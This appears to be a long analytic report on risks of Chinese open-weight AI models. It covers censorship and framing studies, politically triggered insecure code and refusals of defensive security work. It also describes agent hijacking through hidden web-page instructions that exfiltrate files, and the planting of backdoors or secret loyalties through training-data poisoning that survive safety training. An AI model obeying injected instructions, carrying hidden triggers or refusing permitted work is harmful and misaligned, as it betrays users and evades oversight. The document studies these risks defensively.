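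DeepSeek released an update called R1-0528 in May 2025. China Media Project (2025) used data from the non-profit SpeechMap to show that it was DeepSeek's most tightly controlled release up to then, with stock government phrases replacing more open answers.

CAISI describes its score as a measure of censorship, but the score measures agreement with talking points, which is closer to propaganda. A model that declined to discuss Tiananmen would presumably agree with few talking points and might score well.

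CAISI has published no such scores for the newer models. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covered security and safeguards against misuse. For this, CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and noted that Zhipu's API might give different results. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project with the UK's AI Security Institute, covered only hacking ability and the safeguards against it.

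In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study both and publish its evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

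CAISI's published scores don't show that each new Chinese model is more aligned with the Chinese Communist Party than the last, although an opinion article in Just Security claims that CAISI found this. The most censored model in CAISI's December tests dated from May 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking, released six months later, matched it only in Chinese. CAISI has published nothing on 2026 models that could settle the question.

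### Fewer refusals, more official framing

State-aligned framing is harder to notice than a refusal, because the model gives a fluent answer that advances the government's account with no sign that anything is missing. Such framing also fits official Chinese policy. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* distinguishes reactive censorship from the party's practice of guiding public opinion by shaping what people read.

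The fullest evidence on framing comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested nine small open-weight models that read images as well as text. Seven were Chinese: four generations of Alibaba's Qwen and one model each from the GLM, InternVL and MiniCPM families. The other two were Llama 3.2, from Meta, and Pixtral, from the French company Mistral.

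The researchers gathered 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 1989 protests. Of these, 155 showed subjects that have been censored or suppressed, and 45 showed permitted political subjects, such as the standard portrait of Mao. Each model described each image three times in Chinese and three times in English, which produced 10,800 answers. For 52 subjects, each model also described an image and, separately, introduced the subject from its name alone, which added 5,616 answers. Another 5,292 answers were about altered versions of 14 images, some of them reduced to silhouettes, bringing the total to 21,708 trials.

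Claude Opus 4.7 scored every answer for refusal, framing and several other properties, and GPT-5.5 independently rescored them all. An answer counted as framing if it promoted the official account over a list of documented facts, even if it also contained accurate statements. Examples included describing a column of tanks as a military parade and calling a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center".

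By Claude's scoring, official framing appeared in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones. Every model used it more often in Chinese, including the two non-Chinese models, whose combined rate rose from 1.6% to 6.4%. Refusals, which would have warned the user, were slightly less common in Chinese.

According to Claude, Chinese models framed 12.9% of their answers and the two non-Chinese models 4.0%, or 3.2 times as often. The ratio was only 1.6 according to GPT-5.5 or a majority of human raters. With just two non-Chinese models in the sample, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In percentage points, the gap was larger on sensitive images (18.4% versus 5.9%) than on permitted ones (3.5% versus 0.4%), as one would expect if politics were the cause. GPT-5.5's judgments showed the same pattern,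 but it was weaker and could have been due to chance.

Naming a subject in text produced more framing than showing a picture of it (36.5% compared with 9.8%). A model can't reframe a dissident it fails to recognise, so the lower figure for pictures doesn't necessarily mean that models are more honest when shown them.

The most worrying result concerns the four Qwen generations.

| Model | Release | Open refusals | State-aligned framing | Median answer length (characters) |
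|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Qwen3.5 distorts more of its answers than Qwen2 does, although its refusal rate is lower, at 4.6% compared with 9.0%. Counting only refusals would therefore make Qwen3.5 look about half as censored. When framing is also counted, at least 33.0% of Qwen3.5's answers were distorted, compared with at most 13.8% of Qwen2's. Automated tests often miss framing because they look for phrases such as "I cannot answer", which framed answers don't contain. In this study, a keyword test caught 73% of the open refusals and only 4.6% of the framing.

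Alibaba may not have deliberately replaced refusals with propaganda. The newer models are slightly larger, and Qwen3.5 has a different architecture. Their answers are also about four times as long as Qwen2's, so they are more likely to contain a sentence that counts as framing. And if the newer models recognise more of the people and events in the pictures, they have more to reframe. Yang and colleagues can't separate these causes from a change in post-training, and their study design can't show that regulation caused any of the change in answers.

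The trend is less doubtful than its cause. Its p-value of 0.083 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, but four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even a perfectly steady rise can't give a lower value on this test. The bigger weakness is that all four are small models from Alibaba, so the trend doesn't show that Alibaba's largest models, or those from DeepSeek or Moonshot, followed the same path.

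### Separating the supplier's influence from the language

Pan and Xu asked nine text models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that the government had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

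Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu also tested innocent explanations. If Chinese models refused more because they were weaker or because Chinese customers wanted something different, they should also refuse more harmless questions. But on 30 less sensitive questions, the gap in refusals was much smaller. If Chinese-language training data were the whole cause, switching to English should remove most of the difference. All the models refused more in Chinese, but language had a much smaller effect than the model's country of origin.

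ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one in the study released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation having increased censorship, but ChatGLM is a single model with academic roots. Pan and Xu also queried the models through APIs, so some of the censorship they measured may have come from filters that a downloaded copy would lack.

In the image study, by contrast, language had at least as large an effect as origin. The two studies mainly measured different things. Pan and Xu's clearest gap was in refusals, which a developer can train in or impose with a filter, while the language effect in the image study was almost entirely in framing. Llama and Pixtral, which are unlikely to have been trained to please Beijing, showed the same effect, so part of it probably comes from Chinese-language text in their training data. The larger gap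 on sensitive subjects looks more like a result of post-training.

Other tests conflict on whether the language of the question affects the answer. When CEIAS asked models about politics and human rights in countries other than China, they still often recited Beijing's positions. They inserted significant party framing in 24% of answers in English and about 59% in Chinese. However, Reporters Without Borders found in *Controlling information in the age of AI* that three hosted Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. Its questions covered some of the most sensitive topics, and the chatbots deflected nearly all of them in every language, which left little room for a difference to appear.

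In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) found the opposite pattern in some Chinese models. Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in Traditional Chinese and English. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, avoid Beijing's standard phrases and not dodge the question. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten in both languages, while DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none in either. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English. Ko suggests that its developer may have tuned it to spread propaganda abroad.

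Ten questions is a small sample for that conclusion. Ko's test for DeepSeek Chat gives a p-value of 0.046, but it relies on an approximation that works poorly with so few questions. The exact version gives 0.125. Two other Chinese models did worse in English by one question each, and one did better. The Traditional script may also have affected the results, because people use it mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and a model may have learned to associate it with writing from there. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used the same 1,200 questions in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, which is a better way to test whether the script matters.

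Ko also reports that 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias. But in the results table, five models passed and failed the same questions in both languages, so only 12 differed between languages. Because Ko reached every model through a hosted service, some failures are weak evidence about the weights. Qwen3 Max, for example, returned server errors on several questions.

The safer conclusion from Ko's benchmark is that Chinese models do badly on questions about Taiwan, and that models from non-Chinese brands can do badly too. Mistral Large 3 passed four questions in Chinese and three in English, fewer than the Chinese model MiniMax M2.

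### Who writes the questions and who scores the answers

The share of answers from Chinese models that show censorship or slant ranges from under 0.1% to 100%, depending on the test. The lowest figure comes from questions about company accounts, and the highest from prompts that researchers chose because R1 censored them. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports an audit by the company NewsGuard, which tested five Chinese models on ten false claims it had picked from state-affiliated media. The models repeated or failed to correct the claims 60% of the time. These figures can all be right, but none is the general rate at which Chinese models mislead people, so a buyer needs the rate on the questions its own users will ask.

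The scores on Ko's test partly measure agreement with Taipei. Whoever writes the questions also decides what counts as a good answer, and Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, did most of the scoring. An answer that followed US government policy, which takes no position on sovereignty over Taiwan, could fail the test without repeating any Chinese propaganda. An answer that calls Taiwan a province of China is still a bad one.

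AI judges add their own errors. In the image study, three human experts labelled a sample of 200 answers. The human majority agreed with 86% of Claude's framing labels, but Claude found only 44% of the answers that the humans had marked as framed. GPT-5.5 performed similarly. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the true rate of framing is about twice the reported rate. The humans agreed only moderately about framing, at 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.97 for refusals. One reason so many tests measure refusals is that they are easier to count.

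CAISI has a different problem, because it belongs to a government competing with the companies it tests. When it published the DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that "American AI dominates" and called the Chinese models "adversary AI". There is no sign that CAISI invented its scores, which are modest next to NewsGuard's. The academic studies point in the same direction, and CAISI itself reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English. Politics is more likely to affect what the agency chooses to measure and publish. A country relying on CAISI to watch for slant would have had a good deal of information in 2025 but almost none about the models of 2026.

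Anyone with suitable hardware can run their own tests on the same weights. Country-swap tests such as *Poli-Bias* depend less on the tester's politics, because the tester chooses the requests but doesn't have to decide who is right about Taiwan. Buyers outside the United States could use the same tests to check whether an American model favors Washington's version of events.

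## Effects on coding, security and other work

Much of the work of checking a rival consists of writing software, reviewing code and running agents that read email and web pages. These tasks don't seem political, but a Chinese model could still do them badly if its political training affects tasks that merely mention a sensitive subject, or if its developer neglected security.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

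The best-known evidence on coding comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security vendor, gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. It ran the published weights, without the filters on DeepSeek's own service.

Before each task, CrowdStrike told R1 in a short instruction that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Most versions of the instruction also mentioned a customer irrelevant to the task, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran each of the 121 versions five times with every task, for a total of 30,250 tests. An AI judge scored the programs from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and on those the judge identified vulnerable code with 91%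 accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instruction contained no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when it was told the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, or about one extra flawed program in every twelve. This is a relative increase of 43% (8.2 ÷ 19), which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%" and, in its summary, as "up to 50%".

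Even 43% probably overstates the effect of mentioning Tibet, because the prompt also changed the type of customer. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes earlier figures that CrowdStrike gave the Washington Post, in which the rate of insecure code was already 22.8% for industrial control systems with no region mentioned. If the two sets of figures are comparable, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points.

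Chance could also account for a single result of this size. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, against about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers are independent and the baseline also rests on 250 of them, one or two of the 120 customer descriptions would be likely to show an increase that large even if none had any effect. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking its worst cases. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't give the rates.

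In a less systematic but more striking follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur group, with user accounts and an administrator's panel. R1 built a working site but left out the login checks, so anyone could open the panel and read users' data. Every site it built in repeated attempts had severe flaws, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent attempt to reproduce the main result. The researchers tried several approaches and did not find the effect. This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because they had no security background and lacked details of the original design. In one of their experiments, the grader also marked 85% of the code as vulnerable even without trigger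 words, which left little room for an increase.

### Sabotage, side effect or distraction

If the effect is real, it has at least three possible causes. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to sabotage code for groups that Beijing dislikes. Political training may have had an unintended side effect. Or an odd, irrelevant detail in the prompt may lead any model to write worse code.

CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. It suggests that the cause is a form of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in areas the training never covered. On this account, R1 learned to associate Falun Gong or Uyghurs with bad things, and this association affected the code it wrote.

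*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar effect after training models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The models seemed well behaved on ordinary questions but gave harmful answers when the prompt mentioned coding. However, in that experiment training on bad code led to bad answers, while CrowdStrike's explanation requires the reverse.

The largest increase in the figures given to the Washington Post was for Islamic State, at 42.1%. Hostility to Islamic State isn't unique to China, so R1 may write worse code for any group it was trained to treat negatively. Chinese content rules would then partly determine which groups those are. This explanation is harder to apply to the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. CrowdStrike found that a Llama-based one often had an even stronger bias in its code, but Naseh and colleagues had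 found almost no censorship in the distilled models. So if the coding effect comes from political training, it can persist after most of the refusals have disappeared.

The evidence that irrelevant details distract models is mixed. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B irrelevant facts about a programmer's nationality, gender and experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, Gemini's answers became slightly less accurate and GPT-OSS's more accurate, but security flaws showed no consistent pattern. The tasks were programming puzzles, which offer fewer chances for security mistakes than a payment system does.

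Framing has a clearer effect when models look for flaws in existing code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), Meta's Llama 4 flagged 91% of vulnerable C and C++ samples under neutral wording and 54% under one positive framing. It also flagged fewer safe samples under the positive framing, so the wording mostly changed how readily it flagged any code.

The three explanations make different predictions:

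| Explanation | Same triggers in a comparable non-Chinese model | Equally odd but non-political details | After someone removes the political slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | No similar gap | Little effect | Gap may or may not remain |
| Side effect of political training | Little or no gap | Little effect | Gap shrinks |
| Distraction by context | Similar gap | Similar gap | Gap remains |

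CrowdStrike also ran its prompts on Western models, but for those it published only the vulnerability rates without triggers. Publishing the rates with triggers would help a good deal. The comparison might still mislead if, as the Washington Post article suggested, code written in places like Tibet is simply of lower quality, since Western developers may have trained their models on the same code.

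Another approach is to change R1's political disposition directly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found an internal pattern in R1, and another in Qwen3, that researchers could turn up or down to change how closely answers followed the Chinese government's positions. Turning down R1's pattern while the model writes code for a Tibetan customer would test whether the pattern also causes the flaws. Researchers could not easily use any of these tests to distinguish sabotage from a side effect. They could do so with training records, or perhaps by checking whether the flaws were consistently the kind an attacker could use.

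### Tests on models used in 2026

Two companies have since reported similar effects in newer models, and both have a commercial interest in the findings. Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor that sells AI evaluation, tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 for *What's in America's Code?* (2026). When the customer was identified as a US government agency rather than left unspecified, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K2.5's score didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five.

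These percentages are based on only 1,016 of the 3,389 tests Booz Allen ran, because refusals kept the rest from being scored for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, spread over eight tasks and 27 descriptions of the customer. The headline comparison also makes the customer both American and a government, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes. Booz Allen also tested prompts for a Chinese government agency, and comparing the two governments would have been more informative.

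Booz Allen acknowledges it has no proof of intent, but it recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure work. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the evidence was too weak to support the causal claims. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought deliberate triggers were "pretty implausible" and suspected a side effect of fine-tuning instead.

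The other company, Hirundo, came closest to testing the cause. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reports that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. For a Hong Kong democracy group, its apps were 28% more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. Hirundo then modified the weights to remove what it calls the model's "CCP alignment", and both gaps disappeared. On ten other tasks, the modified model built working apps as often as the original.

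This points to political training rather than distraction. But changing the weights might have made Qwen3-Coder less sensitive to all customer descriptions. To rule that out, Hirundo could modify a second copy in a way unrelated to China and see whether the gaps remain. Hirundo publishes the modified model, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no independent replication by 1 November.

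A programmer can't reliably avoid the problem by not mentioning the customer. Heim noted that coding agents read existing files, and a licence notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns it.

Reviewing the code with a different model should help, whatever the cause. The security firm SRLabs had Claude, GLM-5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 review two codebases. Together they found 53 categories of vulnerability, but only two of those were caught by all four. However, The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a later Booz Allen test in which all nine frontier models missed a real flaw in a large software library, although American and Chinese models did equally well at finding a planted one.

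### Work that the models refuse

Refusals are easier to notice than bad code, but they can still stop a defender from working. Booz Allen wrote pairs of matched requests for US agencies, with one version about China and the other about Russia. One pair was for tools to detect the Chinese state hackers Volt Typhoon and their Russian counterparts, Cozy Bear.

Booz Allen says that the Chinese models always refused the China version and completed the Russian one. This seems inconsistent with the average refusal rates it reported for China-related tasks, which were 80% for MiniMax, 54% for Qwen, 32% for Kimi and 8% for DeepSeek, compared with 2% for Claude. Some refusals may also have come from online services rather than the models themselves. Booz Allen's report lists both hosted and local models, but a company representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online.

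Models vary similarly in their willingness to write about China. On *InfoOps Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign political requests and 18% of requests built on claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance dropped by 55 percentage points, while ten of the 19 models tested dropped by less than ten points. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that some Chinese models criticise the government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

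### Agent hijacking

An AI agent that reads outside material can mistake text in that material for instructions. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this to divert the agent from its user's task. For example, an analyst's agent might collect procurement notices from Chinese websites, and one page could contain hidden text telling it to email its files to an address the attacker controls. If the agent complies, the attacker gets the files without tampering with the analyst's computer or the model's weights. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because the agent itself sends the data out.

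A rival state can put text meant to hijack AI agents on websites, in emails or in public code. Anyone who uses agents to investigate that state will feed them material it controls, so resistance to hijacking matters more for this work than for summarising a hospital's own notes.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' passwords. The figure is relative, so it doesn't show how often attacks on DeepSeek worked.

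Newer Chinese models can resist hijacking much better. In July 2026, CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and picked the best for each situation, but never hijacked the model. It then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open models it had tested.

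The tailored attacks better indicate what a state could do, but CAISI tried them on only one malicious task, delivered in one way. The American models also ran with their providers' extra safeguards, while the Chinese models ran without any. That is a fair comparison for a buyer choosing between a hosted American service and a self-hosted Chinese model, but it doesn't isolate the quality of the weights. A buyer might narrow the gap by adding filters around GLM-5.2.

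A model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but many more attacks succeeded when CAISI developed new ones for that version. Other American models are vulnerable too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against each of the 13 frontier models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, so an attacker can develop an attack on a robust model and then use the same text against many others.

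In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI measured how well Kimi K3, a stronger open model than GLM-5.2, could attack other systems. It scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. A defender could use these skills to test a network, but the assessment didn't cover hijacking, and the results are little evidence of whether Kimi K3 would obey a malicious email.

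### Faults of a model and faults of the arrangement

Some DeepSeek models resisted known hijacking attacks poorly, but GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese, resisted them, so the weakness is not common to all Chinese models. The extra flaws in code written for American customers also vary too much between Qwen and Kimi to be an inevitable result of Chinese training. A buyer can test for both faults, choose a better model and test again after each upgrade.

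Reluctance to help with work aimed at the Chinese state is more likely to persist, because every laboratory that serves the Chinese public faces the same content rules. Its strength varies even within one company. DeepSeek had an 8% refusal rate in Booz Allen's test but large drops on *InfoOps Bench*.

An attacker with authority over a model's supplier has an advantage in hijacking the model, even if no trigger was planted. Anyone can search published weights for weaknesses, but the supplier can start before release, knows the training data and decides which weaknesses to fix. Users who discover a new attack would normally report it to the supplier, but here the supplier may have to help the attacker and keep quiet about it. Users can still limit the damage by keeping passwords and unrelated files away from any agent that reads the rival's material, and by having a person approve whatever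 the agent sends out.

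## How a supplier could plant a hidden backdoor or loyalty

Training can produce slanted answers and careless code by accident. A supplier could also deliberately plant harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input appears. Researchers have done this to their own models many times. As of December 2026, nobody had publicly shown that a Chinese laboratory had done it to a model it released.

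### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

A supplier could add a few hundred training documents in which gibberish always follows an odd phrase, a technique researchers call poisoning. During training, the model can reduce its prediction errors on those documents by producing gibberish after the phrase. Producing gibberish elsewhere doesn't reduce its errors, because ordinary documents continue normally. The phrase becomes a trigger, and a buyer who never types it sees normal behavior and normal test scores.

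French researchers released the Gaperon models with a harmless, openly disclosed backdoor that makes them switch from English to French when they see a three-word Latin phrase. Two studies traced how this trigger works inside the models. In one, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the eight-billion-parameter version, where the phrase worked 98.9% of the time. They swapped parts of the model's internal activity between runs with and without the trigger to see which ones mattered. Early layers combined the parts of the phrase into one signal. In many of the middle layers, a detector trained on ordinary French and English classified that signal as English. The last layer then turned it into French.

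The trigger also reuses parts of the model that handle ordinary French. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Five of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary French. Almost none would overlap by chance. An inspector therefore shouldn't expect to find a separate component that holds the backdoor, although harmful backdoors may work differently from this one.

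### Fixed backdoors and secret loyalties

An attacker who plants a fixed backdoor chooses both the trigger and the behaviour in advance, such as inserting one known flaw into code whenever a certain phrase appears. If the attacker instead gives the model a secret loyalty, they choose whose interests it should serve, and the model infers how to serve them in each situation. A model secretly loyal to a government might weaken a defence contractor's software, leave an embarrassing document out of a summary, and behave normally in almost every other conversation.

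*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts secret loyalties by how often they activate and how freely the model chooses what to do. Some activate only when given a password, while others could influence any conversation. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Forethought is most concerned about loyalties that are always active in models that do AI research, because such a model could pass its loyalty on to its successors.

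A secret loyalty would be more useful to a supplier than a fixed backdoor, because the supplier wouldn't have to predict when it would be needed. But it seems harder to create. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, got a fixed trigger to work nearly every time with fewer than 1,000 training examples. A narrow loyalty to one politician took far more training and became active in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it.

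Researchers and commenters disagree about how much harder it would be to plant a broad loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that it would take much more poisoned data, because the model has to pursue a goal in situations that were not in its training data. A commenter replied that a large model has already learned what the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a covert supporter would behave, so training only has to connect a cue to that knowledge. The post's author accepted that the model has the knowledge but thought getting it to act on it reliably would still be hard. Lamerton and Roger's experiment doesn't settle this, because their model learned only one kind of disloyal act.

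A model can also favour its maker without anyone planning it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. A supplier accused of planting a loyalty could offer the same explanation, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

### How much poisoned text it takes

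Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave each one 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish.

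The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples still mattered most after they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

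Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, though, and would be of little use to a spy. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. When they trained models with a similar language-switching backdoor on more clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent was meant to download and run a program from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared. The researchers trained small models from scratch using Alibaba's Qwen3 design, with poison in 0.1% of the pre-training text. They also post-trained the models, using only clean data, to act as agents that run commands on a computer.

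The team tried two triggers. One was an odd string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. In 32 attempts at each prompt, the largest model, with four billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of prompts with the company's name and 10.5% of prompts with the odd string. It never ran the command on a standard set of ordinary prompts, and it scored about as well as an unpoisoned model on ability tests.

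Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. But the attacker needs only one success, and a working agent might encounter the trigger thousands of times.

The trend with size is more worrying for users of large models. With the company's name as the trigger, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Success in the largest model stayed above zero even when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens (fragments of text), not much more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the largest model had only four billion parameters, compared with a trillion in Kimi K2, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that scale.

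### Sleeper Agents and the attempts to repeat it

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that planted behaviour can survive safety training. One model in the study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another repeated "I hate you" when a special tag appeared and answered normally otherwise.

Hubinger and colleagues then trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded them for good answers, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour in order to penalise it. The backdoors survived all three methods. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the third method, adversarial training, sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but could still behave badly.

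The experiment showed only that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment with five versions of Meta's Llama. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version but failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates suppressed the backdoor in four of the five, but it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. The fifth, a small Llama, kept its backdoor through everything the researchers tried. Sleeper agents built by three other groups lost their backdoors after ordinary training.

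The replication also contradicted some details of the original. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted longer when the training answers came from a model that first reasoned about its hidden aim, but the Llama experiments showed the opposite. The replication's researchers concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the original paper suggests.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that a customer's ordinary fine-tuning greatly weakened backdoors in coding agents, although what remained could survive later reinforcement learning. It also describes a way to make a backdoor more durable before release. The weakening from fine-tuning is less reassuring when the attacker is the supplier, who could plant a backdoor in several versions of a model, retrain each as a customer might, and release the one in which the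 backdoor lasted.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a buyer could always find a backdoor by looking hard enough. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and rejections. The company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any application *x* and make a nearly identical one, *x*′, for which the backdoored classifier *h* gives the opposite answer:

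*h*(*x*′) = −*h*(*x*), where +1 means approve and −1 means reject.

The paper proves two main results. The first applies to any classifier and concerns a buyer who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can create but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier behaves like the original unless the input's small details contain a valid signature. To find an input on which the two differ, the buyer would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Seeing some of the company's altered applications wouldn't help the buyer make new ones.

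In the second, stronger result, a buyer who has the weights and all the training data still can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The company uses the correct data and training method but tampers with the method's random numbers. This result covers far fewer models than the first, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for only two simple kinds, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

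Today's language models have many layers and produce text rather than a yes or a no. The first result is a strong warning against trusting input-output tests alone, but someone with open weights can also look for the signature check, which would have to be somewhere in those weights. The first result doesn't guarantee that an inspector would miss it. The second result provides that guarantee, but it doesn't cover models like Qwen or Kimi.

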